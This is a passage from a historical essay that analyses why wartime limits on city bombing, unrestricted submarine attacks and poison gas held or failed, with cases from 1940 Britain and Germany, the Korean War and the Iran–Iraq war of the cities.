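The Luftwaffe was also busy in France, and its leaders had built it mainly to support armies. Legro, citing the historian Richard Overy, notes that even Germany's heavy bombers had to be able to dive-bomb, which made them less effective in long-range attacks on cities. Britain had crossed a recognised limit, but Germany did not retaliate because Hitler saw no use in a wider air war at that moment.

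### From Directive 17 to the attack on London

France surrendered in June, but the British government, now under Winston Churchill, refused to make peace. Hitler ordered preparations for an invasion, codenamed Sea Lion. In Directive 17, issued on 1 August, he told the Luftwaffe to win control of the air by attacking the RAF's aircraft, airfields and suppliers, including aircraft factories. He reserved for himself the right to order "terror attacks" as reprisals. The main offensive began on 13 August.

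On the night of 24 August about a dozen German bombers bombed London. Their intended targets were aircraft factories at Rochester and Kingston and oil tanks at Thameshaven, on the Thames east of the capital. Legro gives the death toll as four. Hitler had forbidden attacks on London without his permission, and nearly all accounts treat the raid as a navigation or bombing error. Sallagar mentions a wartime rumour that British interference with German radio beams had sent the crews off course.

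Churchill later recalled that his cabinet wanted to retaliate and "to raise the stakes". The next night Bomber Command sent about 100 aircraft to Berlin. They did little damage, but further raids followed on 28, 30 and 31 August. The raid on 28 August caused a few casualties in the city centre.

By 30 August Hitler had authorised an attack on London. In a speech on 4 September he promised to "eradicate" British cities if Britain attacked German ones on a large scale. On the afternoon of 7 September about 300 bombers and 600 fighters attacked the London docks, and 250 more bombers came after dark, guided by the fires. About 1,000 Londoners died in those two raids. By the end of the year the death toll in Greater London had reached 13,596.

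Even for this attack, Hitler told Göring to concentrate on docks and public utilities. He wanted to keep the deliberate destruction of residential areas in reserve as a means of causing mass panic. The order made little difference to the people being bombed, because night bombing was so inaccurate. Basil Collier, a historian whom Sallagar quotes, compared a crew's chance of hitting a precise target in a defended city at night to a blind darts player's chance of hitting a double twenty.

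### Accident or plan

Scharre and Lamberth argue that "accident, miscalculation, and emotion" broke a limit on bombing cities that both governments wanted, and that each believed it was only retaliating. In their account, neither government suddenly decided that it would gain by bombing cities. The order of events fits their account well. A mistaken raid on London led to raids on Berlin, and an angry Hitler then sent his bombers to London in force.

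This account depends partly on whether the British believed that the first raid was deliberate. Sallagar says they must have, because the Luftwaffe had already bombed British ports and an invasion seemed close. Legro replies that the raid was so small that they had good reason to suspect an accident. Some writers go further and say that Churchill knew from intercepted messages that Hitler had banned attacks on London. Legro traces this claim to an interview reported by David Irving, and nothing else confirms it. Irving is an unreliable source, since a British judge found in 2000 that he had deliberately distorted historical evidence.

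There is better evidence that Churchill was already thinking about Berlin. In July he asked for the RAF to be ready to bomb the city by 1 September, in case Germany attacked London. That shows he had a reply in mind, but not that he was looking for an excuse, since many governments prepare retaliation they hope not to use.

The German records are no clearer. Sallagar found only one German source that mentioned the mistake, a popular history by Cajus Bekker. A staff officer in the book recalls a message from Göring that demanded the crews' names and threatened to transfer their commanders to the infantry. Legro, citing the same book, says the crews themselves were sent to the infantry. Sallagar warns that Bekker gives no documentation, so it is uncertain how the Luftwaffe reacted to the error.

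Sallagar's main argument against the accident theory is that Germany would have attacked London even without the Berlin raids. On 30 June, eight weeks before the stray bombs fell, General Alfred Jodl of the German high command wrote a plan for defeating Britain that included "periodic terror attacks, proclaimed as reprisals", once the Luftwaffe controlled the air over southern England. On 13 August a draft order for the invasion proposed a "ruthless" air attack on London, if possible on the day before the landing, so that fleeing crowds would block the roads. The high command was therefore considering attacking London, and falsely presenting terror raids as reprisals, before Britain bombed Berlin.

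Sallagar also offers a reason for the timing. By late August the Luftwaffe had not defeated the RAF, and the German army and navy thought a landing on a defended coast would fail. Hitler had publicized the invasion and did not want to be seen to abandon it. A spectacular attack on London might force Britain to surrender, and if not, it would still distract attention from the cancelled landing.

Sallagar admits that no record survives of how Hitler made the decision. Sallagar's best evidence for the motive is a note by Admiral Erich Raeder, the head of the navy, from a meeting on 14 September. Raeder suggested that Germany avoid losing prestige by cancelling the invasion at a moment of great success in the air, and Hitler agreed. But the meeting took place a week after the attack began, so the note may show how Hitler hoped to use the bombing rather than why he started it.

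Sallagar thinks revenge was at most a secondary motive, partly because Hitler had dismissed equally weak raids on western Germany a few months earlier. But raids on a capital may have mattered more to him than raids on the Ruhr. Berliners could see that the RAF was not beaten. Legro also treats the bombing of capitals as a separate limit that had held until then.

The stray bombs probably affected the timing of Germany's attack on London and gave Hitler a convenient excuse. But by late August he had other reasons to attack, so they do not show that an accident can start a bombing war between governments that both want to avoid one. In May, when he lacked those reasons, British raids on German soil had not led to a similar attack.

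### Bombing as a form of bargaining

In *Bargaining and Bombing During World War II in Europe*, Quester (1963) treats the air war as bargaining of the kind Schelling described. He starts from the fact that restraint on bombing lasted "for an unexpectedly long time", although historians had often treated the war as almost unlimited, with poison gas as the great exception.

Much of what happened in the first year of the war is consistent with each side holding back for fear of reprisal. Both governments promised Roosevelt that they would not bomb civilians, on the explicit condition that the enemy did the same. Hitler first ordered his forces not to provoke an air war, and in Directive 17 he reserved terror attacks as a possible reprisal. British planners worried constantly about giving Germany an excuse. Each government could hold back without trusting the other, as long as it expected that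 bombing cities would bring damaging retaliation.

In a 1966 book, Quester suggested that Churchill's raid on Berlin was also meant to provoke Hitler into bombing London. The Luftwaffe was attacking the airfields of Fighter Command, the part of the RAF that defended Britain, and a change of target would give them time to recover. By 7 September, the Luftwaffe had damaged so many airfields and control stations that Fighter Command was struggling to keep its aircraft in action. The Luftwaffe switched to London that day, which relieved the airfields.

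Legro finds little direct evidence that Churchill bombed Berlin to draw the Luftwaffe away from British airfields and onto cities, and thinks the theory seems plausible mainly because it matches what happened. Sallagar objects that Churchill ordered the raid on 25 August, about two weeks before Fighter Command's position became critical. The Luftwaffe had begun its concentrated attack on the airfields only the day before, so Churchill would have had to foresee both how well that attack would work and how Hitler would react to a few bombs on Berlin.

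Bargaining explains why both sides held back better than it explains how that restraint ended, because it requires each side to recognise what the other is offering or threatening. Hitler did not treat Britain's bombing of German industry, which began in May 1940, as a broken bargain, but when Britain bombed Berlin in August, he reacted as though Britain had started the exchange.

### Britain's drift into area bombing

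Hitler ordered the German attacks on London, whereas the British moved over nearly two years towards bombing whole cities. Sallagar attributes the British shift mostly to the problems of bombing at night. Crews could not find small targets in the dark, so they attacked towns believed to contain them. In the summer of 1940 the Air Staff still warned that night bombing must not become "mere indiscriminate action". But if a crew missed a factory and hit the houses around it, commanders could say the factory had been the target.

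The main changes in the RAF's instructions, as Gray describes them, show how the permitted target grew.

| Date | What the RAF could attack |
|---|---|
| September 1938 | Unmistakably military targets, in the narrowest sense |
| June 1940 | "Military" targets in the broadest sense, including transport links useful to an army |
| October 1940 | Oil and aircraft production, with heavy destruction in large towns to affect morale |
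| July 1941 | Transport and civilian morale, with "area attacks" on industrial towns on moonless nights |
| February 1942 | Chiefly the morale of civilians, especially industrial workers, "without restriction" |

The July 1941 order named towns on the Rhine, such as Cologne and Düsseldorf, because crews could find targets beside water more easily in the dark. The order of 14 February 1942 came before the arrival of Sir Arthur Harris, the commander who became associated with area bombing. Sallagar regards that order, the final step, as approving what Bomber Command was already doing, and thinks it met less resistance for that reason. Gray similarly observes that gradual change made the decisions easier to take.

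Britain widened its bombing more deliberately than the word "drift" may suggest. At each step, officials wrote down a broader aim and ministers allowed the raids to continue. In July 1940, before any bombs fell on London, Churchill wrote that only "an absolutely devastating, exterminating attack by very heavy bombers" could defeat Hitler. That same month Sir Charles Portal, then head of Bomber Command, asked for a wider spread of targets, partly because it would alarm more Germans. The October order, issued during the bombing of London, listed fear and hardship among its aims.

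Sallagar notes that the government could have stopped the slide toward bombing cities only by halting the bombing offensive. After the fall of France, Britain had few other ways to attack Germany and none that reached German industry. It could hardly give up bombing, even though the bombers could not hit factories without hitting homes. Restraint failed partly for technical reasons, but the government chose to go on bombing once it knew how inaccurate the bombers were.

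Even after gradual escalation had led Britain to bomb cities deliberately, officials still described the policy in terms of its earlier limits. In 1943 Sir Archibald Sinclair, the air minister, told Portal that he stressed military and industrial targets in public to satisfy church leaders, whose criticism might damage the crews' morale. Harris thought this unfair to the crews and wanted the Air Ministry to admit that the devastation of cities was "in fact produced deliberately."

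### Reprisals that did not settle the score

Sallagar argues that British leaders misjudged Germany because they expected it to share their idea of a fair reprisal. They assumed that a raid on one capital justified a raid of similar size on the other, after which the exchange could stop. Later, Churchill asked for "proportionate retaliation" and wanted to drop one heavy parachute mine on a German city for every one that fell on a British city. Portal proposed answering each attack on a town with a single attack on a German town.

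This way of thinking had influenced British plans before the war. Ministers hoped that Hitler would avoid bombing cities if Britain did, since he would not want neutral countries to condemn him for starting. Sallagar points out that Hitler had already broken enough promises to suggest that he could always invent an excuse. The same ministers feared that he would open the war with a massive attack on London, which the Luftwaffe lacked the range to carry out. Britain therefore prepared for two different wars and built up neither its fighters nor its bombers as fully as it might have.

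The misjudgment was particularly risky in August 1940 because Germany could drop far more bombs on London than Britain could drop on Berlin. If the British hoped to end the exchange by retaliating in kind, they were inviting a bombing contest that they expected to lose. Hitler did not accept that the two sides were even. He called the Berlin raids a provocation, ignored the German bombs that had prompted them, and promised revenge a hundred times greater.

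Sallagar oversimplifies when he attributes the difference to national attitudes, contrasting a British sense of moderation with a Nazi belief in violence. Churchill's own account says that his ministers wanted to raise the stakes, which goes beyond retaliating in kind. And Hitler could ignore an attack when retaliation did not suit him, as he had in May. He seems to have used the word "reprisal" to justify what he had already decided to do, rather than to follow a rule about how large a reply should be.

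German announcements were also inconsistent. Koch (1991) notes in *The Strategic Air Offensive against Germany* that the armed forces' bulletins did not call the raids on London reprisals until 14 September, a week after the raids began, and still listed docks, factories and railways as the targets. By February 1941 Hitler had concluded that reprisal raids strengthened the enemy's will to resist.

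Hitler also misjudged Britain. He thought the fall of France would persuade it to negotiate, and then that bombing London might force it to surrender. Instead the raids hardened British opinion and made a settlement less likely.

Misreading the enemy may have delayed escalation as well as caused it. In the spring, Hitler apparently mistook deliberate British raids for the work of someone who had panicked, and he did not retaliate. Had he understood in May that the British cabinet had approved the raids, he might have answered them sooner. In August, British leaders probably mistook a German navigation error for a deliberate attack, and they bombed Berlin in response.

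## Why the limit on poison gas held when others failed

Between the world wars, governments condemned three ways of fighting as inhumane: bombing non-military targets, attacking merchant ships with submarines, and using poison gas. In September 1939, Britain and Germany wanted limits on all three. By October, German submarines had largely stopped observing the limits on attacking British shipping. The limit on bombing lasted about a year, and neither country ever used gas against the other. The three cases are unusually comparable because the same governments were fighting over the same stakes.

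The strength of the law does not explain why the limit on gas held when others failed. The major powers accepted a rule in 1930, and reaffirmed it in 1936, that a submarine could not sink a merchant or passenger ship without first providing for the safety of the people on board. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned gas, but many states reserved the right to use it against an enemy that used it first. The limit on bombing rested only on the promises of 1939, not on a treaty, yet it outlasted the limit on submarines.

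### Four explanations of why accidents spread

Legro wanted to know why some wartime accidents lead to escalation while others pass without a response, and tested four explanations.

The Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz used "friction" to mean everything that goes wrong between a plan and its execution, such as bad weather, fear and false reports. If friction causes escalation, escalation should be most likely where operations are complex, fighting is intense and information is poor.

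A "security dilemma" arises when the steps one state takes to protect itself make another feel less safe. Legro illustrates it with a legend about King Arthur, in which two wary armies are negotiating when a soldier draws his sword to kill a snake, and both sides start fighting. On this view, limits fail when striking first brings a large advantage or when a side must use a weapon or lose it.

Traditional organisation theory holds that armed forces prefer to attack because they want independence and certainty. On this theory, they would push for escalation with any weapon they have trained to use.

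The fourth explanation, which Legro favours, is military culture, meaning a service's beliefs about the right way to fight. If a weapon fits those beliefs, the service will treat an enemy's accident with it as a provocation that requires a response. Otherwise, the service will accept that the incident was unintended, play it down and try to reassure the enemy.

The table gives Legro's judgment of whether each explanation predicts an accident or escalation, followed by what happened.

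| Case | Friction | Security dilemma | Traditional organisation theory | Military culture | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British submarine sinks the *Oxley* | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| British submarine meets the *Bremen* | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| German submarines | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bombing, Britain | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bombing, Germany | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
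| Gas, Britain | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Gas, Germany | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Culture predicts the outcome correctly in all seven rows, but the comparison is less fair than it looks. Traditional organisation theory predicts "yes" in every row, so it could never match a record in which Britain and Germany behaved differently. Legro also made these judgments knowing the outcomes, and some are debatable. He gives the security dilemma a "no" for bombing on the grounds that no single raid could do devastating damage, yet British ministers had feared exactly such a raid before the war.

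### Orders that one captain obeyed and another did not

On the evening of 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, the German submarine U-30 torpedoed the British passenger liner *Athenia* northwest of Ireland, killing 112 people. Hitler hoped to avoid a long war with Britain and any war with the United States, and had ordered his submarines to keep strictly to the rules. Their commander, Karl Dönitz, had repeated the order by radio that day.

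U-30's captain, a young officer named Lemp, said he had mistaken the liner for an armed cruiser that was zigzagging without lights. Legro rejects both details. The evening was clear, and at about 800 yards Lemp should have been able to see that the ship had lifeboats and no guns. Legro attributes the mistake to training. Dönitz had taught his crews to be aggressive and never to miss an opportunity, and they learned the procedure for sparing merchant ships only on the eve of war. When the news reached Berlin, Hitler and Admiral Raeder were convinced that no German submarine could have done it, but Dönitz thought one of his captains might have.

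The British government called the sinking deliberate and introduced defensive measures, some of which stretched the rules. German submariners then cited those measures when they argued for an end to the restrictions on them.

British submariners, by contrast, had learned mainly to scout and occasionally to attack warships, because the Royal Navy regarded the battleship as the decisive weapon. The navy's first submarine attack of the war, on 10 September, was also an accident, in which the *Triton* sank another British submarine, the *Oxley*. In December the *Salmon* sighted the German liner *Bremen* at 2,000 yards. The *Bremen* was carrying troops, which made it a lawful target, but the *Salmon*'s captain surfaced and ordered it to stop, as the rules required. A German aircraft then drove the submarine away.

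Lemp and the captain of the *Salmon* acted strikingly differently under orders to observe the rules, but they were only two men, and another U-boat captain might have let the *Athenia* pass. The sinking of the *Oxley* adds little evidence, because sinking a friendly warship crosses no limit. Britain also had less to gain from attacking merchant ships, because its surface fleet had already cleared much German trade from the sea. Legro replies that the Royal Navy had neglected such attacks even when it expected to fight Japan, which depended heavily on shipping.

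Scharre and Lamberth trace the failure of limits on submarine warfare to problems any navy would face. A submarine depends on staying hidden, but to stop and search a freighter it must surface, where the freighter can ram it or shoot at it. It also has no room for another ship's crew. At the start of the First World War, German submarines mostly followed the traditional rules. But Britain had begun arming merchant ships in 1913. Churchill, then in charge of the navy, told Parliament that the guns were purely defensive, while the government instructed captains that they could treat any approaching submarine as hostile. Germany abandoned restraint altogether in January 1917.

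In 1939 Britain armed its merchant ships again. Radio made even unarmed ships dangerous, because they could report a submarine's position to the navy. Within weeks Germany allowed its captains to attack without warning if a ship sailed without lights near Britain or used its radio when stopped.

The US Navy's conduct suggests that these practical problems mattered more in the long run than culture did. According to Legro, the US Navy, like the Royal Navy, neglected the submarine between the wars. Yet it ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. The decision was deliberate and came after the limit on submarine warfare had collapsed elsewhere, so it does not contradict a theory about accidents. But it suggests that culture did more to determine who broke the limit first than whether the limit would survive.

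### Two air forces

Legro explains the events of 1940 in the same way. Germany did not retaliate when Britain bombed its industry in May, but Britain retaliated within a day of a stray raid on London. The RAF had built itself around the long-range bomber. Hugh Trenchard, its chief for much of the 1920s, claimed that bombing's effect on morale was twenty times its material effect. He kept officers who agreed with him, and the colleges founded in those years spread the doctrine.

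Churchill had opposed unrestricted bombing as late as 7 May 1940 because he thought Germany was stronger in the air. Three days later he became prime minister. Air officers were pressing him to bomb Germany, and he had few other ways to strike it. The Luftwaffe, by contrast, ranked destroying enemy air forces first and supporting the army and navy second.

This argument is weaker for Germany. Its "no" in the table is accurate only until the end of August. In September the Luftwaffe bombed London on Hitler's orders, though the Luftwaffe's culture could hardly have changed in a few weeks.

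### Gas incidents that led nowhere

The limit on poison gas held even though it seemed easy to break by accident. General Hermann Ochsner, who headed Germany's chemical warfare troops, argued that a surprise gas attack would give the attacker a large advantage. The British, Americans, Germans and Soviets each held tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas, which blisters the skin and lungs. Several incidents could also have served as a pretext for a government that wanted one.

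In September 1939, Polish defenders used mustard gas at a bridge at Jasło, killing or injuring several Germans. German officers assumed, correctly, that the Polish high command had not ordered its use. The German Foreign Ministry wanted to use the incident for propaganda, but General Franz Halder, the army's chief of staff, stopped the plan.

In the summer of 1941 the German command received five reports of Soviet gas attacks. Twelve soldiers had mustard gas wounds. The command conceded that the Soviets might have dropped a single gas bomb, but took no action. That July the Soviet government announced that it had captured a German manual on gas attacks, and the official German news agency quickly explained that it was only a training guide.

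British officials were just as reluctant to make an issue of gas. Late in 1940 they heard that Italy might use it in Ethiopia. The commander in the Middle East suggested threatening retaliation, but the War Office refused, fearing that a threat Britain might not carry out would reveal weakness to Germany. It also wanted no publicity if Italy did use gas.

The worst incident came in December 1943, when German aircraft bombed the Italian port of Bari and hit an American ship carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs. Gas spread through the water and over the town. Legro estimates that the raid killed about 1,000 civilians, as well as soldiers, and that the gas caused many of the deaths. The Allies censored the news and kept medical reports vague. When secrecy became impossible, they prepared a statement that they would use gas only if the enemy did so first.

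Early in 1944, at Anzio, a German shell struck an Allied store of chemical weapons, and a cloud drifted towards the German lines. The Allied commander told his German counterpart that it was an accident, and the German believed him. The evidence for this exchange is thin, since it comes from a story told by Lord Ritchie-Calder, a British wartime propaganda official.

Some of these incidents test the theory better than others. The gas at Bari belonged to the Allies and harmed people on their own side of the lines, so the Allies had no gas attack to avenge. Jasło and the Soviet reports are closer to the stray bombs on London, because Germans had been hurt and their commanders had to decide whether the enemy had done it deliberately. In both cases, though, the German army was advancing quickly and had little need for gas.

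Legro traces the restraint to the armed forces' distaste for gas. British army officers disliked the civilian chemists who came with it and looked down on technical specialists. The RAF did not want gas to replace high explosive and incendiaries in its bombers. When Sir Hugh Dowding, the former head of Fighter Command, proposed in a 1942 draft article that Britain drop mustard gas on Germany, the chiefs of staff made him remove the sentence. German officers wanted fast advances, and gas would have burdened their supply lines and slowed their troops.

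That last reason is hard to separate from a sound judgment that gas was not very useful to Germany.

### Little to gain and a plain line

Scharre and Lamberth argue that by 1939 governments knew that gas would not change the outcome of a battle and that the enemy would retaliate with it. In the First World War gas killed about 90,000 people, less than 1 per cent of the dead, and troops with protective equipment usually survived it. In its plans against a German invasion, Britain preferred explosives for troops landing on the beaches but would have used gas on captured ports, where dockworkers had no protection.

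Legro disagrees about what governments believed. In a 1939 review, the British expected chemical troops to play a larger part in the next war than in the last, and after trials that December, officials called gas "a potential weapon of great value". Both accounts can be right, because a surprise gas attack might win ground, but the advantage would shrink once the enemy put on masks and retaliated.

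Fear of retaliation is probably why Britain and Germany did not use gas when they bombed each other's cities. Uselessness cannot explain their restraint, because civilians had much less protection than soldiers, and Giulio Douhet, the Italian theorist of air power, had recommended dropping gas and explosives on them together.

Even when both sides fear retaliation, they need a limit that both can recognise. Schelling's standard example of such a focal point was "no gas". Some of the other rules he considered, such as allowing gas only against soldiers, only by defenders or only after a warning, might have been fairer or made more military sense. But one wrong guess about which rule the enemy had in mind could have ruined the chance of any limit.

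Gas was also easier to control than bombing. Scharre and Lamberth point out that leaders could keep gas in central stores, whereas bombers flew every night and one lost crew could hit the wrong target. Unlike a stray bomb, a gas attack would show that somebody had decided to escalate.

A simple rule such as "no gas" makes clear what would count as a breach, but governments still have to establish whether one has occurred. In 1941 the Germans spent weeks working out whether Soviet forces had used gas. When Churchill promised in 1942 to retaliate if Germany used gas against the Soviet Union, his military chiefs were alarmed, partly because they could not check Soviet claims.

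A simple rule is also not enough if a weapon is valuable. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, Britain proposed banning submarines completely, a rule as simple as "no gas". France and other countries refused because they wanted to keep submarines, and settled for complicated rules about how to use them.

### Why the same states had used gas in 1915

Most of these governments had also accepted limits on gas before 1914. A declaration signed at The Hague in 1899 banned projectiles that spread asphyxiating gas. In April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German soldiers opened canisters of chlorine by hand and let the wind carry the gas to the French trenches. It injured or killed about 6,000 men. In response to protests, the German government said the ban covered only projectiles, but its army had already fired gas shells twice, without much effect.

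When the limit on gas broke in 1915, nobody yet knew how little gas would achieve. The armies had expected a short war and were desperate to end the stalemate in the trenches. German leaders also feared that France would use gas first, because the French had tried gas grenades and American newspapers had wrongly reported a French gas shell. This fear of being second, one of the dangers in a security dilemma, helped to break the limit.

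The early gas attacks had poor results. At Ypres, German soldiers hesitated to follow their gas into the gap it had opened. When the British released chlorine at Loos a few months later, the wind blew it back on them. By the end of the war the two sides had fired 66 million gas shells, and they understood both the weapon and the defences against it.

The German army's culture had not favoured gas in 1915 either. Legro describes its officers as sceptics who agreed to try it because it might restore movement to the front. They set aside their reluctance when they badly needed a new weapon, which suggests that culture restrained Germany in 1939–41 partly because its army was winning without gas.

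Both sides in the First World War used gas on the battlefield but not against enemy cities. *Rethinking the Relevance of Self-Deterrence* (Michaels, 2024) attributes this to fear of retaliation and of turning neutral countries against whichever side attacked cities first. Aircraft could carry little at the time, so the temptation was smaller than it became in 1940. Even so, Schelling's contrast between "no gas" and "some gas" seems too sharp, because the two sides observed a limit that permitted some gas.

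### The part played by stigma

After 1918 most governments regarded gas as especially cruel, although a few soldiers defended it. General Amos Fries, the head of the US Chemical Warfare Service, thought it was as "sportsman-like" as the machine gun. But stigma alone can't explain why the limit on gas held, because people also condemned submarine attacks on merchant ships and the bombing of civilians, and the limits on those failed.

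Michaels argues that fear of reprisal cannot explain all of this restraint. Germany did not use gas against Poland, Norway, Belgium, the Netherlands, Greece or Yugoslavia, although none of them was likely to reply with it. Britain did not threaten to retaliate on behalf of an ally until Churchill promised the Soviet Union that it would. Michaels calls this kind of restraint "self-deterrence", in which leaders hold back because they fear consequences that the enemy has not threatened, such as damage to their reputation.

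Michaels considers three possible reasons why Germany did not use gas against countries such as Poland and the Netherlands. Gas may have offered no military advantage, Hitler and his generals may have had bad memories of it, or they may have feared hostile opinion, an arms race and eventual use by Britain. Michaels finds the third reason at least as plausible as the others, but it combines concern for reputation with ordinary fear of British gas. The first reason is hard to dismiss because Germany defeated these countries so quickly without gas. The bombing of Warsaw and Rotterdam also shows that foreign opinion did not restrain Hitler much.

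The second reason, bad memories, is the weakest. A British gas attack injured Hitler in 1918, but *History*'s *The Nazis Developed Sarin Gas but Hitler Was Afraid to Use It* finds little or no solid evidence that the injury affected his decisions. His government murdered millions of people in the Holocaust, many of them with gas, so he had no general objection to killing with it.

The stigma against poison gas may have mattered more for the procedures it encouraged than for its moral force. Because gas was politically sensitive, governments required approval from the highest level before anyone could use it. That made an unauthorised attack less likely, even where leaders felt no moral objection.

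### Where the explanations differ

If fear of reprisal were the only restraint, governments would use gas against enemies that could not reply in kind. Japan did so in China, which had no chemical weapons, but Germany did not in Poland or Greece. Fear of reprisal therefore cannot be the whole explanation, though Germany's ability to win quickly without gas can account for much of the rest.

Britain's reaction to Japan's use of gas is a harder test. In 1942 the army preferred to overlook it because retaliating might bring gas attacks on India, which was poorly protected. By 1944 India was no longer at risk, but the chiefs of staff still refused to accept the evidence that Japan was using gas. Legro takes this as a sign that they were acting from culture rather than calculation. But they refused on 28 June 1944, three weeks after the Normandy landings, when British retaliation in Asia could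 have given Germany a reason to use gas in France.

Germany's last months fit the cultural explanation better. Facing total defeat, its leaders had less to fear from retaliation, yet its forces gave chemical stocks priority on scarce transport so that no accident would give the Allies a pretext. After a leak in April 1945 contaminated the area around a depot, German commanders wanted to tell the Allies where the stocks were, but Hitler refused. Legro mentions another historian's suggestion that Hitler may even have ordered gas attacks and that officers did not carry them out. If so, the officers' attitudes were decisive, though they might have been protecting German civilians rather than following a belief about how to fight.

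Three cases from one war cannot separate these influences. Compared with submarines and bombers, gas was less useful, easier to keep under control, covered by a simpler rule and less popular with the officers who would have used it. Any of these differences could have mattered. The cases also affected each other, since leaders deciding about gas had already seen the other limits fail. *Culture Clash*, Desch's review of cultural theories in security studies, concludes that they may usefully supplement explanations based on power and interest. The evidence here fits that conclusion, since culture helps explain why particular accidents did or did not spread, while the practical differences better explain why the submarine limit eventually failed for everyone and the gas limit held.

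Most later breaches of the gas limit resembled Japan's. Egypt used chemical weapons in Yemen's civil war in the 1960s, and Bashar al-Assad's government used them in Syria, even after joining the treaty banning them. Scharre and Lamberth note that many victims of such attacks were civilians without the protective equipment that modern armies carry.

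## Bombing and limits in Korea and the Iran–Iraq war

The Second World War suggests that a limit is more likely to last when each side can retaliate, when the limit is simple and when breaking it would bring little advantage. Two later wars help test these ideas. In the Korean War (1950–1953), American bombers burned most of North Korea's cities while the United States took care not to bomb China. In the Iran–Iraq war (1980–1988), the two governments agreed to stop attacking each other's towns but went on fighting at the front.

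### Limits between the great powers in Korea

North Korea invaded the South on 25 June 1950. President Harry Truman sent American forces, which fought under a United Nations (UN) command led by General Douglas MacArthur, and within days he allowed air attacks on North Korea itself. The orders, quoted in *The Ethics of Bombing Civilians After World War II* (Conway-Lanz, 2014), permitted attacks on airfields, depots, troop columns and other "purely military targets", and required pilots to "stay well clear of the frontiers of Manchuria or the Soviet Union". Manchuria is the part of China that borders Korea. Truman and his secretary of state, Dean Acheson, mainly wanted to avoid provoking the Soviet Union into a general war.

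China entered the war anyway, in October 1950, and its soldiers, supplies and fighter aircraft came from Manchuria. The United States still did not bomb the bases there. MacArthur's aircraft attacked the bridges over the Yalu, the border river, but only at the Korean end. China and the Soviet Union did not bomb the American bases in Japan or mount large raids on Pusan, the port that handled most of MacArthur's supplies. No treaty set these limits. The Yalu was a conspicuous line of the kind Schelling described, although some American pilots crossed it while chasing enemy fighters.

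From November 1950, Soviet pilots secretly flew MiG-15 jets from Manchurian airfields against American aircraft. The jets carried Chinese or North Korean markings, and the pilots had orders to avoid areas where the enemy might capture them if they bailed out. American intelligence officers heard Russian on the radio, but the US government kept quiet because a public accusation would have brought demands for retaliation. This breach of the war's limits did little harm because both governments concealed it.

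Nobody used nuclear weapons either, though fear of nuclear reprisal explains less of this restraint than it would have a decade later. The Soviet Union had tested its first bomb only in 1949 and had no good way to reach American cities. Truman alarmed his allies in November 1950 by saying that the bomb was under consideration, and the following spring he sent nuclear bombs to the western Pacific. But the United States still had reason to fear a conventional Soviet attack on Western Europe. American planners wanted to save their limited stock of bombs for such a war, and they saw few suitable targets in Korea.

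### How North Korea's cities became targets

North Korea could not bomb the United States, and American fighters destroyed its small air force within weeks. Yet American commanders did not burn North Korean cities for the first four months of the war. In early July General Emmett O'Donnell, who commanded the bombers, asked to set fire to five industrial cities, as his service had done in Japan. MacArthur answered that he was "not prepared to go that far yet". He allowed attacks with high explosives on military targets inside those cities, and accepted that bombs would miss and kill people. The US Air Force calculated that crews had to drop 209 bombs for an 80 per cent chance of hitting a target 20 feet wide and 500 feet long.

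In October General George Stratemeyer, who commanded MacArthur's air forces, asked to bomb "over the widest area" of Sinuiju, a city of more than 60,000 people on the Yalu. MacArthur's headquarters refused because Washington's policy ruled out such an attack unless the military situation clearly required it.

Stratemeyer asked again on 3 November, after Chinese troops had joined the fighting. MacArthur refused because he hoped to use Sinuiju's buildings, but he let Stratemeyer burn the road and rail centre of Kanggye and other towns "as a lesson". By that evening MacArthur had agreed to let him burn Sinuiju as well. Conway-Lanz suggests that MacArthur may have changed his mind because of reports that more than 850,000 Chinese soldiers had gathered in Manchuria. Two days later Stratemeyer wrote in his diary that every "installation, facility, and village in North Korea" was now a military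 target.

On 8 November bombers dropped 500 tons of incendiaries on Sinuiju and destroyed 60 per cent of its built-up area. According to the US Air Force, at least half of the built-up area was gone in 18 of North Korea's 22 major cities by the end of the war. The Soviet ambassador estimated that the bombing had killed 282,000 people.

The RAF had taken nearly two years to move from bombing German factories to bombing whole towns, whereas MacArthur made the largest change in a single day. Both still described their targets as military while widening what the term covered. MacArthur had Stratemeyer add a sentence to the new orders saying that all such places "can only be regarded as military installations". Press releases then reported attacks on "supply centers" and counted destroyed "buildings", more than 145,000 of them by the autumn of 1951. Conway-Lanz argues that the norm against targeting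 civilians survived, because American leaders almost never claimed that the population itself was a legitimate target, but he concedes that it gave Koreans "meager protection". Commanders under pressure could satisfy the rule by changing the definition of a military target, without anyone else's agreement.

Between July and November, North Korea's allies entered the war. Conway-Lanz thinks Washington stopped restraining MacArthur because the wider war it had feared had already begun, with China rather than the Soviet Union. North Korea's inability to retaliate does not explain the destruction, because the country was just as weak in July, before the restraints were lifted.

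MacArthur's choice of places to keep sparing supports this explanation. He exempted hydroelectric plants, whose destruction might have brought in more Chinese troops, and Rashin, a port close to the Soviet border. At the end of the war, the air force estimated the damage at 5 per cent in Rashin and 75 per cent in Pyongyang, the capital. The exemption for the power plants ended in June 1952, when American aircraft attacked them while armistice talks were stalled.

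Restraint towards China gave MacArthur a reason to be harsher in Korea. He told the UN that his forces would obliterate North Korean centres to "offset tactically the handicap" of not attacking the bases in Manchuria. Limits between great powers can therefore shift violence onto a weaker country.

### The first war of the cities

Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980. By 1984 the war had become one of attrition along a front that moved little. Iraq had the stronger air force and could bomb Tehran and the cities of western Iran. Iran relied mainly on artillery, which could reach Basra and other Iraqi towns near the border.

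On 7 February 1984, after Iran refused a ceasefire, Iraqi president Saddam Hussein ordered air raids on eleven Iranian cities. Iran attacked Iraqi cities in return, and the exchange died down on 22 February. It was the first of five rounds that became known as the "war of the cities".

Both governments had already shown interest in outside inspection. In 1983 Iran asked the UN to examine its ruined towns. The inspectors' report, *Mission to Inspect Civilian Areas in Iran and Iraq* (United Nations, 1983), covered damage in both countries. In February 1984 Iraq asked for "effective international supervision mechanisms" to protect towns, in letters that the UN circulated.

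### A truce for towns only

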